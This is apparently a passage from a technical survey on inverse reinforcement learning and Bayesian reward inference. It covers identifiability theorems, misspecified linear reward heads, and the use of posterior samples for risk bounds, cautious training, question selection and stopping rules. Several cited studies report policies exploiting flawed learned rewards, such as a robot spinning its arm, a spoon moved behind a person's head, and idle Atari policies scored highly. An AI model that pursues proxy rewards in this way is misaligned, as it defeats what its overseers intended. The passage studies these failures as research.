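Watching the person in the altered building would help resolve the ambiguity by showing whether turning right is valuable in itself. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh note that infinitely many rewards may fit the behaviour observed in one fixed environment, and they study a learner that can choose more environments in which to watch the expert. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

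Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. They assume maximum-entropy experts, who maximise their return plus a bonus for varying their actions. If such an expert has policy π, then

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v(s) is the expert's value in state s, including the bonus. Any choice of v gives a reward that explains the policy, so one expert leaves one free number per state. A second expert with the same reward but different transition probabilities or a different γ gives a second formula for r, with its own values. Setting the two formulas equal eliminates r and leaves one linear equation for each state and action, with 2|S| unknown values, where |S| is the number of states. A constant added to every reward always remains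 undetermined. The reward is therefore identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1.

Rolland and colleagues checked this in a grid of 100 squares, with one expert whose moves were random 40% of the time and another whose moves were random 20% of the time. The condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. The condition also held for two experts who differed only in their discount factor.

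No number of experts is enough if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Someone who can't influence the weather makes the same choices whether or not they like sunshine, so their choices can't reveal that preference. Linear features can remove this ambiguity too. With d independent features, the reward adds only d unknown weights to the 2|S| values. If no weighted sum of the features is constant, the condition for exact recovery is a rank of 2|S| + d.

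Rolland and colleagues tested this on a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. The model has 20 levels of capital and 20 levels of productivity, and productivity changes independently of the firm's choices.

| Possible rewards | Rank needed | Rank found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reward for each state and action | 799 | 552 | Not identifiable |
| Weighted sum of three known features | 803 | 803 | Exactly identifiable |

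The three features were sales, remaining capital and investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The improvement comes from ruling out every reward that isn't a weighted sum of these features, such as one with a separate term for high productivity, so its reliability depends on the list of features.

One expert in one environment can also be enough. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) study tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the expert's policy changes as the end approaches. They compute the set of rewards that would produce the policy and keep only those the features can represent. In one 5 by 5 grid with a wall, demonstrations could not determine the rewards of the squares along the left side. The ambiguity disappeared when the reward had to be a weighted sum of the negative distances to two landmarks.

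Shehab and colleagues show four placements of the landmarks. In three of them, the expert's policy determines the reward exactly, and in the fourth it determines the reward only up to a constant. This ambiguity arises, for example, when the landmarks are in opposite corners. The distances to them, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, then add up to 8 from every square, so raising both weights equally lowers every reward by the same constant. Demonstrations would therefore reveal the difference between the two weights, but not the value of either.

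Finding an optimal policy often doesn't require knowing the reward exactly. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two experts produces an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would add no information. In a windy grid with 400 states, the reward was never identifiable, but after four experts, each acting under a different wind, further experts added no information. A policy trained on the recovered reward was then optimal under winds the experts had not faced.

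These theorems assume that the observer knows the experts' exact policies and β. With a finite number of demonstrations, a direction that barely passes the rank test may remain almost as uncertain as one that fails. Errors in the transition probabilities also make the test unreliable. Rolland and colleagues give a safe limit for these errors, based on the matrix's distance from losing rank. With 20 actions and γ = 0.9, the errors must be smaller than about a sixth of that distance.

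*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers an expert whose reward changes over time and depends on unknown features. One method finds the explanation with the fewest reward changes, exactly and in polynomial time. The other looks for the smallest number of features whose weighted sums explain the whole policy, using an approximation that standard optimisation can solve. Even with the right number, the features would not be unique, because any invertible mixture of them, with the weights adjusted to match, produces the same rewards. But the same Gaussian prior on the weights would give a different posterior for each mixture, except those that only rotate the features.

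## What happens when the true reward is not linear in the features?

The identifiability results assume that some w reproduces the true reward. But people's preferences may not be linear in the features, and a frozen backbone may not encode something they care about. In either case, every w is wrong, but the posterior still narrows as comparisons accumulate.

### What an imperfect fit can cost

Write the true reward as a linear part plus a remainder:

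r(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s), where |e(s)| ≤ ε in every state

For a fixed policy, the true value and the value computed from the head differ by the expected discounted sum of the remainders. Each step contributes at most ε before discounting, so the difference is at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

An agent that follows the best policy under w·φ gets a return at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below the best possible return. This is because the value computed with the head may be too high for that policy by up to ε/(1 − γ), and too low for the truly best policy by up to the same amount.

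The loss can reach this limit. Suppose an agent chooses once between two rooms and then stays there, with γ = 0.9. The true rewards are 0.9 and 1.1 per step, but the head gives both rooms a reward of 1, so ε = 0.1. The agent has no reason to prefer either room, and if it picks the worse one, its discounted return is 9 instead of 11. For an undiscounted game of T steps, T replaces 1/(1 − γ), so an error of 0.01 per step can lower the score by up to 20 points over 1,000 steps.

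Nobody knows ε, because calculating it would require the true reward in every state. Held-out comparisons test only the states that appear in them, while ε is a maximum that also covers states only the trained policy will reach. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel within a clip. Maximising w·φ tends to lead the policy to states the head overrates, so the errors that matter most may be missing from the test data.

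A partial check for non-linearity is to fit a non-linear head to the same frozen features. If the non-linear head predicts held-out comparisons no better than the linear one, the linear form is probably adequate for those comparisons. But neither head can use information that the features leave out.

### A reward that no weights can represent

Suppose someone likes tea with milk or with lemon, but not plain tea or tea with both. The two features, milk and lemon, are binary, and the reward is 1 when exactly one of them is on. A linear head assigns a reward of 0 to plain tea, w₁ to tea with milk, w₂ to tea with lemon, and w₁ + w₂ to tea with both.

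Adding a constant does not make the errors small. Under any such head, the rewards for milk and lemon have the same total as the rewards for plain and both. The true totals are 2 and 0, so the absolute values of the four errors must add up to at least 2, and ε must be at least 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is then at least 10, which guarantees nothing because all returns lie between 0 and 10.

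Now suppose the person compares all six pairs of cups equally often, following the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1.

| Pair | True chance of preferring the first | Chance under the linear head |
|---|---|---|
| Milk or plain | 0.73 | σ(w₁) |
| Lemon or both | 0.73 | σ(−w₁) |
| Lemon or plain | 0.73 | σ(w₂) |
| Milk or both | 0.73 | σ(−w₂) |
| Milk or lemon | 0.50 | σ(w₁ − w₂) |
| Both or plain | 0.50 | σ(w₁ + w₂) |

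The first two rows have equal and opposite effects on w₁, and the next two have equal and opposite effects on w₂. Setting both weights to zero fits the last two rows exactly. Because the expected log-likelihood has only one peak, w = 0 is the best linear head.

Under the Laplace approximation, each comparison adds zz′/4 to the curvature at w = 0, an average of 1/6 for each weight. With a prior variance of 1, the posterior standard deviation of each weight after n comparisons is 1/√(1 + n/6), which is 0.30 after 60 comparisons, 0.10 after 600 and 0.03 after 6,000. The estimated difference between milk and plain tea stays near 0 although the true difference is 1, so more data make the observer more certain that the person doesn't care.

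A third feature, equal to milk times lemon, solves the problem, because the true reward is milk + lemon − 2 × (milk × lemon). The head is still linear in the enlarged list of features, so a program can still store feature counts, as long as it computes the product at each state before summing over states. It is hard to know which products to include, and including all the pairwise products of 64 features would add 2,016 weights.

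### Where the posterior goes when w cannot be zero

Bayesian REX requires w to have length 1, so the posterior lies on the unit circle and excludes w = 0.

On average, the likelihood is highest at the four diagonal points (±0.71, ±0.71), which represent four different tastes, such as liking both ingredients or disliking both. But the log-likelihood per comparison is only about 0.00065 higher there than at the worst points on the circle, (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). After 600 comparisons, a diagonal point is expected to be only about 1.5 times as probable as one of the worst points.

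Chance has a much larger effect. Let S be the sum of the feature differences z, each the preferred cup minus the other. The log-likelihood of w exceeds that of −w by w·S. S is zero on average, but after 100 comparisons of each pair its length is typically about 24. The direction of S is then billions of times more probable under the posterior than the opposite direction, and most of the posterior probability lies within a few tens of degrees of S. A second set of 600 answers from the same person would probably give a quite different direction with similar confidence.

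The posterior therefore concentrates on indifference under a Gaussian prior, but under the unit-length constraint it concentrates on a preference that depends on chance. The advantage of the diagonals would outweigh the noise only after several hundred thousand comparisons, and which of the four diagonals the posterior favoured would still depend on chance.

The constraint also causes a smaller error when the product feature is available. The true weights, (1, 1, −2), have length 2.45, which the constraint rules out when β is fixed at 1. The best unit-length weights, about (0.36, 0.36, −0.86), give tea with both ingredients a reward 0.15 lower than plain tea, although the person likes both teas equally.

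### Why a narrow posterior can be wrong

The tea example illustrates a general result. Berk showed in 1966 that, under suitable conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates on the parameters whose predictions are closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average amount by which the log-probability of the data is higher under the true process than under the model. If one w has a smaller divergence than another, its advantage in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of comparisons and eventually outweighs the prior. If several are equally close, as on the unit circle, the posterior need not concentrate on one of them.

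Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) showed that, with enough data, such a posterior is approximately Gaussian around the closest parameters, but its width need not match how much the estimate would vary between data sets. A 90% interval can therefore contain even the closest w in fewer than 90% of data sets. A narrow interval shows that the data distinguish one w from the others in the model, but the whole model may still be wrong.

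Checking how well the linear head fits the answers can reveal an error that the posterior width does not show. With w = 0, the head predicts an even split between milk and plain tea, but about 73 of 100 answers favour milk. The divergence averages 0.074 over the six pairs, so after 600 comparisons the correct model, which includes the product feature, makes the answers about 10¹⁹ times as probable as the linear head does.

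This check works only if the comparisons include the cases where the linear form fails. Suppose nobody ever serves tea with both milk and lemon. The linear head then fits the remaining three cups perfectly with w = (1, 1), and new comparisons of those cups reveal no error. After 600 comparisons, the head's estimated reward for tea with both is about 2 points higher than for plain tea, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the difference. The true difference is zero, about nine standard deviations away, so an agent that maximised the estimated reward would always add both milk and lemon for no benefit.

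### When the backbone cannot tell two inputs apart

The Laplace standard deviation depends on a state only through its features. If a backbone gives an unfamiliar state the same features as a familiar one, the head gives both the same reward and the same uncertainty. For example, the reconstructed Space Invaders frames suggest that the features leave out the player's ship. If so, moving the ship somewhere new cannot raise the head's uncertainty.

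The variation between backbones, which Bayesian REX leaves out, can be much larger than the uncertainty computed from one head. Suppose that in every recording, a robot near a laptop is also near a person. One backbone might encode distance from the laptop and another distance from the person, and both would fit the comparisons equally well. In a new state near only the person, one head might predict a reward of 0 and the other 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both backbones are equally plausible, the overall standard deviation is √(0.01 + 0.25) = 0.51, about five times that of either head alone. More recordings of the same kind would shrink the 0.1 but not the difference between the two predictions.

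A backbone that encoded both distances would avoid this, because the head would have a separate weight for each and the posterior would stay wide in the direction that the recordings do not determine.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, make the same criticism of last-layer Laplace methods in general. They rate these methods low at recognising inputs unlike the training data and medium at calibration (how well stated confidence matches accuracy). They rate ensembles of separately trained networks high on both. These ratings are qualitative and based mainly on image classification rather than reward inference. Ober and Rasmussen's *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019) is more favourable. They tested Bayesian linear regression on learned features, including on data sets with a gap in the training inputs, and found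 that the method generally did well but needed careful tuning.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) makes the main theoretical case for a Bayesian last layer. Networks that use the ReLU function, max(0, x), can produce features that grow without limit as an input moves away from the training data. If the weights are fixed, the predicted probability then approaches 0 or 1. A Gaussian over the last layer's weights limits this confidence because the standard deviation of the logit grows as fast as its mean.

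In the earlier three-trajectory example, the expected difference in reward for the new pair was 0.54, with a standard deviation of 1.02. If the pair's feature difference were 100 times as large, these would become 54 and 102. The preference would then be practically certain under the single best w, but averaging over the posterior would give a probability of only about 0.70.

This protects against inputs with unusually large features, but not against unfamiliar inputs whose features are of ordinary size. Gillis and Trappenberg describe one remedy, which is to constrain the backbone during training so that distant inputs keep distant features. They rate one such method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, medium to high on both counts. Adding this constraint to an existing backbone requires retraining it.

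### Rewards that depend on the wrong features

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured what happens when a reward model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. For each of three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards, they generated 52,326 comparisons from recordings of varying quality, fitted a small neural network to them, and trained a policy on the learned reward. The figures are averages over three training runs.

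| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each learned reward scored the failing policy above the successful one, so the reinforcement learning was not at fault. In the reaching task, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one scored 3.4. The failing robot had learned to spin its arm very fast. Joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward in the recordings, and spinning produced speeds far beyond those in the data. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the robot's performance.

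Removing inputs did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was relevant. In most recordings the spoon approached the mouth from in front, so the signed distance between them predicted success about as well as the absolute distance. The learned reward favoured moving the spoon behind the person's head. As with the three cups of tea, the reward fit well where there were data and was wrong beyond them.

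These networks had two hidden layers, so the results do not measure how often linear heads fail, but they show that a more flexible reward function is not enough to prevent the problem. A linear head whose only feature is the signed distance could not represent the correct reward, and its posterior would still narrow with more comparisons of approaches from in front.

Missing information was just as damaging. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy with the same restricted view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. In the itch task, neither more data nor a larger network helped, but adding a ready-made "has scratched" feature greatly improved performance. That result favours heads with well-chosen features, if someone knows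 which features to include.

Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the range of the training data, but the policy performed even worse. They suggest collecting more varied comparisons, including some chosen during training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) later treated the problem as a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on correlations that do not reflect causes.

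### When the model of the person is wrong

Even when the features are right, the assumed link between reward and behaviour can be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022) study this problem for demonstrations in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They suppose an observer with unlimited data finds a reward that explains the behaviour under the assumed model, then ask whether this reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

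| Assumed model of the expert | Errors that leave the optimal policies unchanged | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | The model cannot guarantee this even when correct |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the entropy bonus |

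None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In the building example, suppose someone turns left and right equally often, and the lounge has a reward of 1. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 infers a reward of 1.11 for the library, but one who assumes γ = 0.5 infers a reward of 2. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, since researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

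Their theorems require exactly the same optimal policies or ranking, so they do not show that a small mistake in γ does much harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how much harm such mistakes do.

Skalse and Abate show that the positive results largely still hold when the reward is restricted to a weighted sum of features, although some of the negative results may not. But a wrong β is harmless only if the reward can be rescaled to compensate. Fixing both β and the length of w prevents this, which is why the unit-length head misjudged the tea with both ingredients even when it had the right features.

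Learning a reward from comparisons of recorded clips requires neither γ nor transition probabilities, but it depends on assumptions about the judge. Tien and colleagues simulated judges who made random mistakes, gave less weight to the early part of a clip, or skipped pairs in which both clips were bad. The resulting policies became much worse, although the reward models still predicted new comparisons accurately. One set of reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models trained on less data, whose accuracy was 98.5%.

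### Detecting a missing feature

If a robot doesn't know about something a person cares about, the person's behaviour may look random to it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this as a warning sign. Instead of fixing β, the robot infers it together with w:

1. Generate 1,500 alternative trajectories by optimising for randomly chosen weights.
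2. For each w of length 1 and each β on a grid, compute how probable the person's demonstration is compared with these alternatives.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to get a joint posterior over w and β.
4. If low values of β are the most probable for every w, conclude that the features cannot explain the demonstration.

When the robot raises the alarm, it can ask for clarification or ignore the input.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights with a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the posterior was spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

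The method failed when a known feature could explain behaviour caused by the missing one. From a different starting position, some people who moved the cup away from themselves also moved it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that they were protecting the laptop. The method also raised false alarms when people were asked to keep the cup near the table. They lowered it gradually, but lowering it immediately scored better under the robot's formula, so single demonstrations looked noisy. The robot still identified the right feature from all 12 demonstrations together.

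The robot has to respond to physical corrections in real time, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficiently a push changes the known features. In a study with 12 more people, they compared learning from every correction at a fixed β with learning less from corrections that the known features explain poorly. Adjusting β brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the intended behaviour when the corrections concerned a missing feature (p = 0.001), but not when they concerned a known one. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes when β was adjusted.

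The same idea could work for comparisons. In the tea example with two features, inferring β alongside a unit-length w would push β down to about 0.1 after 600 comparisons, a clear warning. A careless judge could also produce a low β, but repeating the same comparisons would help tell carelessness from a nonlinear reward. Someone choosing at random would split every pair evenly, while the person in the example picks milk over plain tea 73% of the time. However, if nobody compares tea with both ingredients, β stays high and there is no warning.

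Missing features are harder to detect with a large head, because it can fit more of what people do. In Bayesian REX, some w will fit almost any ranking of the twelve games, so a high β would be weak evidence that the features are adequate. Brown and colleagues leave detecting missing features to future work.

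## What are the posterior samples used for in control tasks?

Each posterior sample is a reward function, so a program can calculate how a policy would perform under thousands of rewards that fit the evidence. Researchers have used these calculations to estimate how badly a policy might do, train more cautious policies, choose which question to ask a person next, and decide when to stop asking.

### Evaluating one policy under every sampled reward

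Because a policy's expected return is w·Φ_π, one estimate of its feature counts Φ_π serves for every sampled w. Brown and Niekum used this in 2019 to evaluate policies with one dot product per sampled reward. In Bayesian REX, the calculation has three steps:

1. Run the policy 100 times, add up the features along each run, and average the totals to estimate Φ_π.
2. Stack the N sampled weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W, and compute WΦ_π. This gives N returns, one for each sampled reward.
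3. Sort the returns and read off the one 5% of the way up from the bottom. This is the 0.05-VaR.

With 9,750 samples and 64 features, the second step takes 624,000 multiplications, and the 0.05-VaR is the 488th lowest return.

If the posterior is right, there is a 95% probability that the policy's true expected return is at least the 0.05-VaR. Brown and colleagues make this conditional on good features, a rapidly mixing chain, and accurate preferences. The bound applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can go much worse. It ignores the error from estimating Φ_π with 100 runs. Because w has length 1, the returns are not in game points, so the bound can help in choosing between two policies but can't show whether either will reach a required score.

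### Scores in Atari games

Brown and colleagues first checked whether the inferred rewards were good enough to train on by comparing Bayesian REX with published results for two other methods, T-REX and GAIL. T-REX fits a single reward network to the same twelve ranked games. GAIL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator and can't use rankings, so it learned from ten demonstrations about as good as the best of the twelve.

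| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 | 370 |

Bayesian REX clearly beats T-REX in two games, but its lead in Space Invaders is about one standard error because scores varied by 483 points across the 30 test episodes. The table doesn't isolate the benefit of the posterior, because Bayesian REX trained its features on extra tasks and gave the learner rewards on a different scale. A policy trained on the mean reward also uses only one reward function.

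### Policies that do nothing

For each game, Brown and colleagues saved four policies, A to D, at successive stages of training on the true score. Ranking them by 0.05-VaR gave the right order in four games, and in Seaquest it swapped only C and D, which were almost equally good. But better policies also tend to survive longer, so a reward that counted steps would have ordered most of them correctly too.

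A policy that never presses a button is a harder test. In Beam Rider and Seaquest it survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps, and in Breakout it never releases the ball. The table compares this policy with policy D and, for Breakout, with the policy trained on the single most probable reward (the MAP policy). The last two columns show the predictions divided by the length of the game.

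| Game and policy | True score | Steps | Predicted mean | 0.05-VaR | Mean per 1,000 steps | Mean minus VaR, per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, D | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 19.4 | 8.8 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| Breakout, D | 41 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| Breakout, MAP | 401 | 8,780 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 11.2 | 53.3 |
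| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Seaquest, D | 888 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 24.6 | 13.5 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 24.7 | 16.3 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing looks good by predicted mean, but its 0.05-VaR shows the risk. The twelve games constrain at most 11 of the 64 directions of w, and none of them shows a player idling for 100,000 steps. An idle step is therefore slightly good under some sampled rewards and slightly bad under others. Per step, this spread is only about twice as large as for policy D, but the idle game is 34 times as long as policy D's.

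In Breakout, the bound penalises the wrong policy. The best demonstration scored only 32, so the demonstrations provide little information about the upper layers of bricks, which the MAP policy reaches. Brown and colleagues suggest that the ranking is consistent with a reward for hitting only the lower bricks. The idle game probably looks much like the opening of every demonstration, so its features are familiar and its spread is small. A low 0.05-VaR can therefore mean that a policy is bad, or only that it does something the ranked demonstrations don't cover.

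Seaquest is the clearest failure. The posterior gives an idle step almost the same reward as a step of policy D, so the idle policy looks 44 times as good because its games last longer. In the recorded games, higher scores went with longer survival, so the ranking did not determine how much reward to assign to each. The prior favours a positive reward for a typical step, which helped lead the posterior to reward survival. Even the 5th percentile of the reward per step is positive, so a longer game raises the bound.

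Adding rankings of the suspect policies corrected both failures. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues ranked one MAP game above the original twelve and one idle game below them. After they reran the chain, the MAP policy's 0.05-VaR rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. (The idle policy's mean return also became negative, so they apparently did not apply the rule about the lowest-ranked trajectory to the new game.) In Seaquest, ranking a 3,000-step stretch of idling lowered the idle policy's 0.05-VaR to −578.2. The new games covered the directions in which the tested policies differed from the recordings. The corrected bounds may be no better for another policy that exploits a different direction.

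In Enduro and Space Invaders, the idle policy doesn't outlast the others, and even its predicted mean is the lowest. Beam Rider is therefore the only one of the five games where the 0.05-VaR fully corrected a misleading mean without extra rankings.

Another Beam Rider test fixed the length at 2,000 steps. A policy that dodged left and right without scoring got a 0.05-VaR of 10.2, correctly below the 19.5 of a policy trained on the true score. But a policy trained on the inferred reward got 38.1, although it scored only 649 points and the policy trained on the true score got 2,135. Training on the inferred reward had produced behaviour that the posterior overrates even at its 5th percentile.

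### Judging human play

One of the researchers also played the games in deliberately different ways. In Beam Rider, all four recordings lasted 1,000 steps.

| Style of play | Score | Predicted mean | 0.05-VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 1,092 | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| Tries but plays badly | 396 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| Moves and shoots but avoids hitting enemies | 176 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Never shoots and seeks out enemy bullets | 0 | 6.6 | 0.8 |

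Both predictions rank the styles of play correctly, so the reward is not simply for appearing active. In Enduro, they again rank good play highest and ramming other cars lowest.

Survival also affects the results in Space Invaders. A player who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing lasted 938 steps and got a 0.05-VaR of 39.0. One who shot only the aliens in two columns scored 315 points but lasted only 728 steps and got a 0.05-VaR of 25.9. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the three styles that scored the most points ranked highest. Cutting the recordings to equal length makes the comparison fairer, but a policy trained on this reward could still be rewarded for hiding.

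### Training a cautious policy

Rather than check a policy after training, one can train it to do well under most of the sampled rewards. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) proposes maximising a mixture of the average and the worst returns:

λ · E[w·Φ_π] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[w·Φ_π]

The expectation is over the posterior. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average return under the worst 1 − α of the sampled rewards, so with α = 0.95 it is the average of the returns below the 0.05-VaR. The 0.05-VaR does not measure how bad those returns are, and it is much harder to optimise. At λ = 1 the policy maximises the mean reward, and lower values of λ make it more cautious.

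Suppose a robot arm can enter a region whose reward per step has an 80% chance of being +2, a 10% chance of being −2 and a 10% chance of being 0. The average reward is 1.4, and the reward in the worst 10% of cases is −2. With α = 0.9, a step in the region is worth 1.4λ − 2(1 − λ), which is positive only if λ is above about 0.59.

The 2020 method solves a linear program and needs a finite list of states with known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed this restriction with a method called PG-BROIL. It improves the policy in small steps:

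1. Run the current policy and compute its return under every sampled reward.
2. Find the return σ that separates the worst 1 − α of the samples from the rest.
3. Multiply the probability of each sampled reward by λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if its return is at most σ, and by λ otherwise.
4. Adjust the policy in the direction that most increases the return under this weighted mixture of rewards, and go back to step 1.

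With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, the multipliers are 4.8 for the worst rewards and 0.8 for the others. A linear head simplifies step 4 because a weighted mixture of linear rewards is also linear. So each update is an ordinary reinforcement learning step with a single weight vector, however many samples there are. That vector changes during training as different rewards become the worst.

Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL on a simulated robot that should collect rubbish on a white floor and stay off a grey border. They gave it three comparisons and three features, for the white floor, the grey border and a piece of rubbish. Under the mean reward, standing on the white floor was worth about as much as collecting rubbish, and a policy trained on it picked up 1.6 pieces per episode. Many of the sampled rewards gave the white floor a negative weight, so a cautious policy could not rely on standing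 there for reward. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces, against 3.4 for the best of the other five methods.

In another task, a robot arm learned from five comparisons in which it never entered a region of unknown value. The sampled weights for that region ranged from −1 to +1, but their mean was positive. This was probably sampling error, since the mean should be zero with a symmetric prior. The policy trained on the mean reward spent 13.5 steps per episode in the region. PG-BROIL spent only 1.7 steps there, and slightly more time at the target than the mean-reward policy did. In Atari Boxing, with three comparisons, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while no other method scored above 1.7.

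These tasks had only two or three hand-written features, and for the rubbish and Boxing tasks Javed and colleagues report the value of λ that worked best. Choosing λ this way requires access to the true reward. Training also became unstable near λ = 0. With 64 learned features and twelve games, caution could lower scores. On the original Breakout posterior, for example, a cautious method would probably have avoided the play that scored 401.

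### Choosing the next comparison

Another response to an uncertain reward is to ask the person something. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose the comparison whose answer should provide the most information about w. For a pair of clips with feature difference z, each of M posterior samples gives a probability p_i = σ(βw_i·z) that the person will prefer the first clip. Let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. The expected information gain, in bits, is

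I = h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(p_i), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here h(p) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer, from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 when both answers are equally likely. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew w, because the person may find the choice difficult.

Suppose that w is equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1), and β = 1.

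| Feature difference z | Chance of preferring the first clip under (1, 0) | Under (0, 1) | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| (0.2, −0.2) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| (3, 3) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

The first question is the best because both kinds of people could answer it easily but would answer differently. An earlier method, volume removal, scores questions only by how evenly the predicted answers are split, so the first two questions score equally. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the ideal question under volume removal is a choice between two identical clips.

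Fifteen people tested the methods in simulated driving and ball-tossing tasks, and 12 people tested them on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from their answers to those questions.

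The same calculation provides a stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty, expressed in bits, the robot should stop when no question's expected value exceeds its penalty. Continuing would not help, because a question's expected value doesn't increase as the robot learns more. The robot can only consider the clips it has, but a linear head lets it consider many pairs of them with little computation. Scoring 500,000 pairs with 100 samples and 64 features takes about three billion multiplications.

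But information about w isn't always useful for the task, because a question may reduce uncertainty about a direction of w that has no effect on what the robot will do. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues instead asked about games played by the policies they were worried about, and those games were not among the original recordings. Merker and colleagues' 2026 method edits the prior before choosing questions, which also directs them towards features that matter.

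### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

The posterior can also show when a policy is good enough to stop collecting demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure a policy's regret under each sampled reward R as

(V*_R − V^π_R) / (V*_R − V^rand_R)

V*_R is the best possible return, V^π_R is the policy's return and V^rand_R is the return from acting at random. A regret of 0 means the policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than random. The robot stops asking when the 95th percentile of the regret falls below a chosen threshold.

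A percentile estimated from a few samples may be too low by chance, so Trinh and colleagues use a more extreme sample. With 100 independent samples, the usual estimate of the 95th percentile is the 95th lowest, but the second highest is a safer bound because it has a 96% chance of exceeding the true value. This correction assumes independent samples. If an Atari chain were equivalent to only about 77 independent samples, as in the flat case, the same rule applied to the 0.05-VaR would require the lowest draw.

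In gridworld and driving simulations, the method was almost always right when it decided to stop, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that tests the policy on held-out demonstrations. In a study with 11 people and a regret threshold of 0.3, participants demonstrated what to do in 22% of the gridworld's states before the robot stopped, compared with 64% for the held-out test and 45% for a rule that waits until the policy stops changing. They rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

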